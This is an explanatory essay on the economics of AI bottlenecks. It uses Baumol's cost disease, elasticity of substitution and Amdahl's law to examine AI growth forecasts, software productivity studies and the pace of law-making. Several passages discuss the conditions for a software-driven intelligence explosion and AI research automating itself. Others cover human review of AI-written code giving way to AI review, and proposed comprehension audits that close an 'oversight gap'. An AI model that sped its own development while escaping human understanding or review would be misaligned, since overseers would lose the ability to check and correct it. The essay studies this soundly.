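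Stagnant services do become harder to afford for anyone whose pay lags behind the average, and *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* quotes a late remark by Baumol that the cost disease "disproportionally affects the poor". The same can happen to public bodies. If wages rise by 2% a year faster than prices and a parliament raises an agency's budget only in line with prices, the agency can pay for half as many people after 35 years, even though nobody voted for a cut in real terms. A government that understood the cost disease would let the budget grow with wages, and faster if the agency had more to regulate.

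With a larger budget, an agency can hire more reviewers and a parliament can hire more committee staff, which raises throughput. Latency also falls if cases were waiting for someone to become free. Suppose an application spends ten months in a queue and then two months on hearings and compulsory notice periods. Enough new reviewers could remove the queue and cut the total from twelve months to two. Hiring even more would not shorten those two months, just as adding a second quartet lets more people hear Schubert that evening but doesn't shorten the performance.

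## How much depends on whether fast work can stand in for slow work?

In the economy of 100 workers, people wanted exactly one lesson for every radio, and extra radios could not make up for a missing lesson. Real buyers are usually more flexible. If radios get cheap enough, some people will follow a language course on the radio and take fewer lessons.

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When radios become 1% cheaper relative to lessons, people buy about σ% more radios per lesson. At σ = 0, they buy the same mix whatever the relative price. At σ = 1, the increase in radios per lesson offsets the fall in their relative price, so each good keeps its share of spending. When σ is below 1, spending shifts towards the good that has become relatively expensive, which is the cost disease. When σ is above 1, spending shifts towards the good that has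 become relatively cheap.

In Nordhaus's data on American industries, differences in productivity growth changed output about three quarters as much as they changed prices. If prices alone caused the differences in output, the elasticity of substitution between industries, σ, was about 0.75.

### One formula for every degree of substitution

The constant-elasticity production function gives total output for any value of σ. It raises the amount of each input to a power, takes a weighted average and then reverses the power. When σ is below 1, the power is negative, so a plentiful input adds little to the average and a scarce one adds a lot, which means the scarce input largely determines output.

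Let x₁ be the number of lessons and x₂ the number of radios, both relative to the start, and let p be the share of spending that went on radios at the start. Then:

total output = ((1 − p) × x₁^((σ−1)/σ) + p × x₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Total output approaches the smaller of x₁ and x₂ as σ falls towards 0, and the weighted sum (1 − p) × x₁ + p × x₂ as σ becomes very large. If radio makers become s times more productive and nobody changes jobs, that sum is (1 − p) + p × s, which has the same form as Gustafson's scaled speed-up. His formula adds slow and fast work as though one could fully replace the other.

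Now suppose that workers move to wherever they add most to total output. The formula simplifies to:

total output = ((1 − p) + p × s^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0, s^(σ−1) is 1/s and the outer exponent is −1, so total output is 1/((1 − p) + p/s), which is Amdahl's law. Amdahl's law therefore describes a process in which fast work cannot replace slow work at all, but the time saved on the fast step can go to the slow one.

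The table uses the lessons and radios economy, in which half the workers make radios at the start. The middle columns show what happens when radio makers become ten times more productive, and the last column shows the limit as their productivity keeps rising.

| σ | Total output at s = 10 | Share of workers giving lessons at s = 10 | Ceiling on total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 91% | 2 |
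| 0.3 | 2.1 | 83% | 2.7 |
| 0.61 | 2.5 | 71% | 5.9 |
| 0.75 | 2.7 | 64% | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 50% | none |
| 2 | 5.5 | 9% | none |

Raising σ from 0 to 0.75 makes only a moderate difference to the effect of a tenfold speed-up. The ceiling on output is eight times higher at 0.75, but the economy approaches it slowly. Even if radio makers became 10,000 times more productive, total output would rise to only about 11 times its starting level, compared with a ceiling of 16 times. So σ matters most in forecasts where AI makes some work almost free.

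### Essential and hard to improve

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. American growth stayed at about 2% a year, though Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that a person in 1970 who foresaw how far the cost of computing would fall might have expected most workers to become obsolete.

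Jones calls a task like choosing the matrix a weak link, meaning that output requires it and other tasks are poor substitutes for it. The standard illustration is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986 because a rubber seal failed. Better engines or computers would not have made up for the failed seal.

Charles Jones had earlier worked with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones to build weak links into a model of AI. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treats AI as the latest stage of automation that has been going on for at least 200 years. In the model, the economy consists of many tasks. Machines do the automated ones, people do the rest, and σ is below 1, so growth is limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

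In this model, automating a task spreads the existing machines over more tasks and concentrates people on the remaining tasks. With σ below 1, automation therefore raises the productivity of labour and lowers that of machines.

In one scenario from Aghion and colleagues, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The share of tasks done by people shrinks toward zero, but workers still earn about two thirds of national income because whatever machines make becomes so cheap. The economy grows at a steady rate. Aghion and colleagues chose the pace of automation that produces this result, and they say that economists don't know enough to predict the real pace. They also apply the model to research, where essential tasks that are hard to speed up can prevent explosive growth even as AI takes over more and more of the work of finding ideas.

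### When people can move and when they cannot

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates the most AI research a company could do if AI took over most of the research tasks, but not all of them. The company has L researchers, and AI can do a share α of the tasks. Tadepalli assumes that σ is below 1 and that the company has unlimited AI labour for the tasks AI can do.

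With unlimited labour, the automated tasks drop out of the formula, and only the remaining share, 1 − α, still holds back the total. Each researcher can now concentrate on these tasks, so every one of them gets 1/(1 − α) times as much human work as before. These two effects multiply:

ceiling = L × (1 − α)^(−σ/(1−σ)) × 1/(1 − α) = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

The factor 1/(1 − α) is there only because people move. If those whose tasks AI takes over cannot do the remaining tasks, it disappears:

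ceiling without movement = L × (1 − α)^(−σ/(1−σ))

With 90% of tasks automated, the ceilings are the following multiples of the original output.

| σ | If freed people take on the remaining tasks | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 0.61 | 366 | 37 |
| 0.83 | about 760,000 | about 76,000 |

When workers can't move between tasks and σ is near 0, automating 90% of the work gains nothing. The same thing happened when radio makers could not become teachers and the economy still produced only 50 lessons a day. Within a company's research staff, people can realistically move, because a programmer who no longer writes code can spend the time designing experiments. People mostly can't move between research and legislation, so the right-hand column applies there.

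Tadepalli uses a baseline σ of 0.61, taken from the research organisation Epoch AI's GATE model of AI automation, and considers values from 0 to 0.83. Over that range, the ceiling with free movement varies from 10 to about 750,000, so it is hardly usable as a forecast. The ceiling also assumes unlimited AI labour. If AI made the automated 90% of the work a hundred times faster, and people could move, the formula with p = 0.9 would give a gain of about 35 at σ = 0.61, roughly a tenth of the ceiling at that σ.

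### What seventy years of automation suggest

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a lower value of 0.3. They rely mainly on studies of how easily firms replace labour with machines. A review of those studies finds an average of 0.3, and more recent estimates lie between 0.4 and 0.7. They think σ between tasks must be lower than these estimates, because firms that face higher wages also automate more tasks, which makes labour look easier to replace.

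The share of American business income that pays for computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. We would expect a falling share if σ is below 1. If computers could easily replace everything else, firms would have spent a growing share on them as they got cheaper.

Jones and Tonetti then ask how much of past growth came from automation. They study the growth of output that more machines and more hours of work do not explain, and split it into two parts:

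productivity growth = baseline + (machines' share of income) × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

The baseline includes people's own improvement at a given task and any other sources of growth. In the American private business sector, productivity grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. The baseline was at most −0.1% a year. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and machines' share of income averaged 35%. Multiplying 3.6 by 0.35 and subtracting 0.1 gives the observed 1.2% after rounding.

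Nearly all the growth therefore came from machines getting better. But if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, and machines had still improved at the same rate, at least 87% of the growth would have disappeared. Machines would have kept doing the same third of tasks, and the other two thirds would have held back the total.

These figures depend on how many tasks firms had automated in each year, which official statistics don't record. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far each task was automated in different years. It estimated that about a third of tasks in private business were automated in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The growth lost by stopping automation in 1950 also falls, from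 87% to 57% at σ = 0.1.

#### The path of output

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. Research produces ideas, which improve machines. Firms automate more tasks, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more research. Firms can also automate research tasks.

In the model, if machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% in 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer gives meaningful results. In a talk in May 2026, Jones presented newer simulations of the faster case, in which growth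 is 13% around 2040.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti approximate as:

feedback ≈ (people's rate of improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of output

The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. Growth explodes if the feedback is above 1. When people improve by 0.5% a year and output initially grows by 3%, the feedback is about 1 at the automation rate of private business (1.7%) and about 2 at that of the computer industry (4%).

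The slow result therefore depends on both σ and the automation rate. Doubling the private-business automation rate to 3.4% raises the feedback to about 1.8. Keeping the original rate but changing σ from 0.3 to Tadepalli's 0.61 raises it to about 1.6, although a full recalibration would also change other inputs. Even with a feedback of 2, an explosion takes decades because people must do the remaining tasks until machines can.

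In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth over the next few decades hardly depends on whether all the weak links are eventually automated. They tried three assumptions: machines eventually do everything, machines never manage 3% of tasks, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The growth paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years.

### Two conditions for runaway AI research

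Tadepalli mainly asks whether AI research could accelerate without additional computers or researchers. He calls such an acceleration a software-driven intelligence explosion. It requires AI to become capable of more research tasks and to do more work with the same computers on the tasks it can already perform.

Efficiency alone is not enough because of the cost disease. AI gets through its own tasks faster and faster, but the tasks people do still hold up the work. Nor is it enough for AI to become capable of more tasks. If the computers can do no more work in total, the company only spreads the same AI labour more thinly.

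Ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. To keep accelerating, every doubling of research effort has to more than double AI's efficiency, and it also has to more than double the ceiling that human tasks impose. Tadepalli calculates the number of doublings as follows:

efficiency return = (growth of efficiency) / (growth of research effort)

capability return = (rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

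Both returns must exceed 1. Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a given result has fallen, and finds that efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. In natural logarithms these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives an efficiency return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

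For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He combines this trend with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the part of the trend that came from more computing power, he gets a capability return of 3.45.

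Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the range of published estimates, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the historical data are too poor to support such an estimate. He is more confident that efficiency is the tighter limit, which was true in 80% of the simulations.

Learning the exact value of σ would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, whereas learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45%. The value of σ can change the ceiling by a factor of tens of thousands when automation is fixed at 90%, but it doesn't determine how soon AI gets to 99%. In Tadepalli's baseline, better software alone removes more than two thirds of the remaining human work in AI research every year. At that pace, the capability return would be 1.35 even if σ were 0. Jones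 and Tonetti's rate of 1.7% a year is far lower because it covers the whole private sector since 1950, most of which is unrelated to software.

The very fast rate is based on 96 test tasks and on the assumption that long tasks in real research are distributed in the same way. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. If experiments limit the pace of AI research, progress might fail to take off even when both conditions are met. An AI with much better judgement than any person about which ideas to pursue could make progress faster than the model predicts, because the model includes such judgement only as higher efficiency on one task.

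### Objections to weak links

Coey (2025) thinks the cost disease is a poor reason to expect little change from AI. Coey's example is like the economy of lessons and radios, but with houses instead of lessons and code instead of radios. Growth falls towards zero as programmers get more productive, because growth statistics weight each industry by its share of spending, and code becomes so cheap that its share is close to zero. Coey argues that people could still be far richer than before, and many industries could have changed beyond recognition.

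The example supports the claim about industries better than the claim about wealth. As with lessons and radios, people end up with at most twice as much of each good. The gain is larger when σ is higher, but it stays below the ceiling in the table. In this family of models, the growth figures already include that gain. Coey concedes that growth can track living standards over time if people's tastes stay the same as they get richer and statisticians measure quality correctly. His case for much larger gains depends on those conditions failing. Artificial light, for example, became enormously cheaper and better without adding much to measured growth.

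Coey's claim about industries is more relevant to dangerous technologies. Gene synthesis makes up a tiny part of national income, so it could become a hundred times cheaper and barely affect the total. A forecast of 2.5% growth in 2075 therefore isn't evidence that research in biology will stay slow. Jones himself warns that weak links may speed up AI's risks while delaying its benefits.

The blog Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour. Jones and Tonetti name tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

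The mathematics partly supports this. If α reaches 1, the human ceiling disappears, and growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's own model when machines take over every task. But σ still matters after that if energy or raw materials become the new weak links, and Bayesian Investor expects limits of this kind. The dispute is mostly about dates. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. Bayesian Investor's date depends on general-purpose robots arriving around the end of the decade, a forecast based largely on progress in software. A parliamentary vote also differs from rewiring a house as a weak link, because an AI able to vote sensibly would still have no legal right to vote.

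Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to how Jones and Tonetti model research. In their model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. Coey also suggests adding AI workers as a third input alongside machines and people, and a separate feedback loop for research on AI. Each change could make growth accelerate sooner. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that contains them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

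Jones and Tonetti also assume a fixed list of tasks, even though some tasks, such as repairing computers, did not exist in 1900. They answer that a new technology usually provides a new way to do an old task. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Acemoglu and Restrepo, whose work Aghion and colleagues discuss, instead model an economy in which people invent new tasks as fast as they automate old ones.

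Adding tasks may not speed up growth. If σ is below 1 and every task is essential, each new task could itself limit growth. Checking AI output may be one such task, since it would be slow work if AI produced ten times as many research results and people had to check each one.

### Can a technical defence replace a law?

The formula could also describe protection against a hazard such as an engineered virus. Its two inputs would be technical defences, which faster research improves, and laws, which a legislature makes at its old pace. If σ were high, good defences could make up for a missing law, but if σ were close to 0, better defences would achieve almost nothing until the legislature passed one.

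Suppose both inputs matter equally at the start, and defences then become ten times better while the rules stay the same and, again, nobody moves between the two. Protection would not change at σ near 0, but it would improve 1.3-fold at σ = 0.3, 2.1-fold at 0.61, and more than threefold at 1. These numbers only illustrate the formula. The estimates of σ used by Tadepalli and by Jones and Tonetti concern computing power, machines and labour, and there is no reason to expect the same values for vaccines and statutes.

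Whether fast work can stand in for slow work probably depends on the defence. An air filter that removes viruses protects the people in an office even if parliament hasn't acted, so it can partly replace a rule. Software that recognises dangerous DNA sequences protects much less by itself. A company that sells DNA could use it to refuse suspicious orders, but the customer could then go to a competitor that doesn't check. Preventing that requires a rule that makes every seller use the software, and improving its accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would not remove the need for one. A vaccine also needs a regulator's approval.

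Jones and Tonetti's treatment of new technology suggests that a model's σ depends partly on how its builder describes the task. If the essential task is to stop people from catching a virus, laws and filters are two ways to do it, and society can use whichever is quicker. But a filter can't replace a law if the task is to decide which experiments a laboratory may carry out.

Substitutes can also improve. Coey notes that recorded music has become a good replacement for many live performances, even those of Baumol's string quartet. A slow legislature would similarly give researchers a reason to look for defences that work without a new law. Coey expects no perfect substitute where people specifically want a human, and some voters may want humans to make decisions about public risk. A defence that needs no new law may still need public money. For example, a government that wanted filters in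 every school would have to get the budget through parliament.

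## Where AI has sped up part of the work, has the slow part taken over?

Programming is the best place to test the models, because AI has changed it more than most other work and programmers leave a record of every stage. They save their changes in small batches called commits. When a piece of work is ready, they open a pull request to ask colleagues to check the changes and merge them into the main version of the program. Periodically, they package the program as a release that other people can install. AI tools first sped up the writing of code, which is the first of these stages. If the later stages are weak links, the gain should shrink between commit and release.

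### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the gain at each stage for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for hosting software projects. The researchers used Microsoft's internal records and public traces to find out when each developer first used an AI tool. They then compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace.

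The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work alone and return a finished pull request. With the effects of all three combined, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code, made 2.8 times as many commits, opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but published only 1.3 times as many releases. The release figure leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves.

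People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would exaggerate its effect. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a packaging tool without AI. Docker adopters settled at 23% more commits, compared with 109% more for adopters of supervised agents, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the gain in commits. The release figure is less reliable because it covers only developers who had published something in the previous eleven weeks, and it varies by tool, from 29% more releases with Claude Code to almost no change with two other agents. The data also come from public projects, so they miss most of the software that companies write for themselves.

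To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues apply the constant-elasticity formula to each stage in turn. Output at a stage depends on what arrives from the stage before, with weight θ, and on human effort at that stage, which they hold fixed. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor of G, then:

growth at this stage = (θ × G^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − θ))^(σ/(σ−1))

They fitted the formula to autocomplete, because autocomplete helps only with the first stage, and got θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. This σ is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. The last column of the table uses the same values to work out what would happen if code became unlimited.

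| Stage | Measured gain from autocomplete | Gain according to the formula | Gain if code were unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting point) | unlimited |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% |

Once developers produce three times as much code, producing even more hardly raises the number of releases. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice what the formula allows for a tool that only writes code. The agents must therefore help with later stages too, and Demirer and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the agents' effects on files, commits and pull requests. They call their model highly stylised. Its least realistic assumption is fixed human effort, because a developer who spends less time typing has more time to review.

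Getting people to use the software after its release is another slow step. Demirer and colleagues tracked four app marketplaces up to May 2026. The number of new apps multiplied in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and changed less in the other two. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

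### The slow share that Amdahl's law would imply

Amdahl's formula can also work backwards, from a measured speed-up to the share of the work that got faster. With 2.8 times the commits and 1.3 times the releases:

1/1.3 = (1 − p) + p/2.8, so p ≈ 0.36

On this reading, coding used to take about 36% of the time needed to produce a release, and the other 64% of the work is as slow as before. The number of releases could then rise to at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times its earlier level, however fast AI writes code.

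The result depends on the measure of coding. Using lines of code instead of commits gives a share of 24% and a ceiling of 1.3. Excluding commits by autonomous agents, as the release figure does, gives a share of about 40% and a ceiling of just under 1.7.

A deeper problem is that Amdahl's law concerns the time one case takes, while these data count how much developers produce. The two measures match only if developers work on one release at a time, their hours stay the same, and each release contains as much work as before. A developer who runs several projects at once can publish more releases a year even if each takes as long as before. Releases may also have grown, just as Gustafson's users made their calculations finer, and counting them would then understate the gain. The 36% is a rough guide to how much of the process AI had reached by 2025, but it is weak evidence of how developers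 spend their days.

### What one company did about review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a case study of the slow step at one mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

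The company reached that point in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Not all of this was due to AI. The main estimate, which compares developers' changes in output with those of colleagues in the same months, is a gain of 46%. Two stricter methods put the average gain at only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and his colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows as people use the tools more. They also regard the company as close to a best case, since it was keen on AI, set no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. In its older code, the measured gain was small and could have been due to chance.

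The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase.

Because the workforce had grown as well, the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. People did more reviewing in total, but the company coped mainly by handing review to AI, and the share of pull requests that a person checked fell:

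| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| a review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the share receiving a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, so the number of commented reviews grew about 1.7-fold, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. If the company had insisted on comments for 39% of pull requests, and reviewers had commented on no more than they did, output could have grown only 1.7-fold, so the rest of the increase depended on relaxing that requirement.

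Waiting times fit this account. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure reached 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 in 2026. The slowest tenth of all merged pull requests got faster again in 2026, because fewer of them went through this slower review.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. But the researchers had no data on defects, outages or how hard the code will be to maintain, and some of those problems may take years to appear.

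### AI research inside the laboratories

Most of the numbers for AI research come from the companies that sell the tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In June 2026, Anthropic put its own figure at over 80% and said its engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code, according to Fortune (2026), which reported this while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nobody outside the companies has checked these figures. Even if they are right, the GitHub results suggest that eight times the code may not mean eight times the research.

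Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic as expecting that "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development" if its staff cannot keep up with Claude's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes this as having already happened. Anthropic has responded much as the software firm did, and now runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. The same article identifies another slow step, deciding which problems are worth working on, at which AI is still much worse than people.

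By August 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development. Anthropic defines this as Claude completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can supervise, correct and approve without understanding the result. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

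The effect on the pace of AI progress itself is harder to establish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claims that delegating work to AI is speeding up the company's research, but adds that AI cannot yet design its own successor unaided. Kornbluh reported second-hand METR's finding that models are improving at about twice their earlier pace. That would fit the pattern on GitHub of a large gain in code and a much smaller one in results. But computing power and staff numbers also affect the pace of improvement, so putting "eight" and "two" into Amdahl's formula would not give the slow share.

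Unlike other work, AI research produces better tools for doing AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, works through simple models of how AI may accelerate its own development in this way. In a note on the paper, published by METR (2026), two of the nine complain that people use "recursive self-improvement" in very different senses and that this has caused much confusion.

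As in Tadepalli's model, the feedback can raise the ceiling on progress only if AI also takes over tasks from people. Each time AI halves the share of the work that stays slow, the ceiling doubles. Starting from the rough GitHub estimate, it would rise from 1.6 to 3.1 to 6.3. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much the slow share has shrunk, because writing code was already the fast part.

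### The novelty bottleneck

Liang's model, which treats human judgement on new questions as the slow part of working with AI, is an attempt to explain why that part persists. Liang divides a task into E decisions. A share ν of them are novel, meaning that the AI cannot guess what the person wants. The person has to specify those, check the output, correct errors and break the task into pieces. If c_v, c_c and c_d are the average costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing up the work, total human effort is:

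human effort = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

A better AI makes the number in brackets smaller, but a task twice as long still takes twice as much human effort unless every term in the brackets falls to zero.

Liang simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions. Telling the AI what to do for a novel decision took one unit of human effort, and correcting an error took two. When 30% of decisions were novel and the AI got 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones right, people spent 0.84 units per decision, more than half of it on corrections. With a stronger AI that got 99% of routine decisions and 70% of novel ones right and caught most of its own mistakes, they spent 0.36. Of that, 0.30 went on telling the AI what to do for novel decisions, which no improvement in accuracy can remove.

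These simulations involved no people, so they show only what follows from the assumptions. Liang admits that the proportional relationship is "essentially bookkeeping", because the model assumes a fixed average amount of human effort per decision. The relationship would break down if one general instruction could settle thousands of smaller decisions, or if an AI learned what the person wanted as it worked. In the second case, human effort could grow far more slowly than the task. Automatic tests could also replace most human checking, though somebody would still have to decide what the program should do.

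At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled but the number of reviews with comments rose only 1.7-fold, so checking did not keep pace with output. This is a further weakness in the model, which assumes that it does. In Liang's formula, c_v falls by the same amount whether the AI's work needs less checking or people skip checks they should do.

### How much of the slow share is a choice

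*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. More reliable AI reduces the need, while more output and higher-stakes decisions raise it. A company that reviews half as much may therefore have no gap or a large one, depending on how much oversight it still needs.

There are good reasons to automate some review. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents leave detailed logs and that a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not tolerate. Automating routine work could also free researchers to supervise. But people who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors in it, and a company may put the hours it saves into making AI more capable. To check for these effects, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies record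 how researchers spend their time and examine serious defects to see why reviewers missed them.

More than one in five code reviews on GitHub now involve an AI agent, according to GitHub figures cited in Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, code output had risen while people wrote fewer review comments per line. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer can read carefully and have nothing to add, but the trend matches the one inside the software company.

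Some projects have instead restricted outside contributions. *The Final Bottleneck*, a programmer's blog post from February 2026, describes an open-source project called Pi, which automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers do not already trust. It also occasionally stops accepting outside contributions for a while. These restrictions allow Pi to keep human review, but they also turn away some useful work.

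Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to add a slow step on purpose. Independent auditors would pick an important piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. This would restore a limit while companies are removing others, and a company that feared falling behind its competitors would have little reason to adopt it alone.

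All this weakens Amdahl's law as a forecast. The law treats the slow share as a property of the work, but in software it has depended partly on policy, which managers under pressure have changed within months. The law is still useful for showing how much output would be lost by keeping the old standard. At the software company, keeping it would have meant about 1.7 times the output instead of 3.1 times.

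### What carries over to legislatures

The figures of 0.25 for σ and 36% for the coding share are no guide to law-making. Demirer and colleagues warn against extending their estimates even to other industries, and law-making differs from software development in several ways. A parliament has a fixed number of seats, so it can't add reviewers as a company can by reassigning programmers. Programmers can run automatic tests on a change and undo it the same afternoon if it fails. No test shows whether a compromise between farmers and environmentalists is fair, and a bad law usually stays in force until the legislature passes another. Most importantly, a bill can't become law without the vote the constitution requires, whereas a manager can drop the requirement for human review of code.

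The pressure on reviewers is more likely to carry over. If AI multiplies the drafts, amendments and expert reports that reach a committee, its members will have less time for each, as the company's reviewers did. They can refuse some of the material, as Pi does, let AI summarise it, or approve more of it unread. At the software company, people approved about half of all pull requests without comment both before and after the surge, so when the number of pull requests tripled, the number of silent approvals did too. A committee could likewise hold every required hearing and vote in the usual number of weeks while its members understood less and less of what they were voting on.

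## Which steps of making a law can AI shorten?

Making a law takes time partly because officials have to work out what it should contain. They gather evidence, estimate costs, draft clauses and sort the public's replies to a consultation. AI should be able to shorten all of this analysis, just as extra analysts would.

People also have to agree, and how long that takes depends on human attention and bargaining. A minister needs the finance ministry's support, committee members have to read the bill and question witnesses, party managers have to find a majority, and all of them answer to voters who may need years to change their minds. The calendar or a statute fixes other waiting periods, such as the minimum period for public comments, the summer recess, or the months before a passed law takes effect.

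People set the pace of both bargaining and fixed waits, but legislators can vote to abolish a waiting period, which they can't do with a disagreement. Some steps also don't fit neatly into one category. An impact assessment is analysis, but if a ministry orders one to delay a decision, it won't want the assessment finished quickly.

### An illustrative four-year law

The law in this table is invented. It takes 48 months, of which 15 are analysis, 21 bargaining and 12 fixed waits.

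| Step | What sets its length | Months now | Months with analysis ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | analysis | 8 | 0.8 |
| Drafting | analysis | 4 | 0.4 |
| Sorting consultation replies | analysis | 3 | 0.3 |
| Agreement between ministries | bargaining | 8 | 8 |
| Committees, debates and votes | bargaining | 13 | 13 |
| Comment period and recesses | calendar or statute | 6 | 6 |
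| Wait before the law takes effect | calendar or statute | 6 | 6 |
| Total | | 48 | 34.5 |

The law is ready 1.4 times faster. If AI did the analysis instantly, 33 of the original 48 months would remain, so the law could be ready at most 1.45 times faster (48/33). Doubling the speed of analysis saves 7.5 months, half the maximum AI could save on these steps. If legislators bargained a third faster, they would save about five months more without any new technology.

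### What official timetables show

Official breakdowns of how long each stage takes are easier to find for agency rules than for statutes. An agency rule is a binding regulation that a government department writes under powers the legislature has given it. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets such rules for workplace hazards, and its 2012 chart, *The Rulemaking Process*, gives a range of months for each stage.

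| Stage | Months | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to make a rule | 12–36 | 24 |
| Developing the proposed rule | 12–36 | 24 |
| Publishing the proposal | 2–3 | 2.5 |
| Comments, hearings and their analysis | 6–24 | 15 |
| Developing the final rule | 18–36 | 27 |
| Publishing the final rule | 2–3 | 2.5 |
| Total | 52–138 | 95 |

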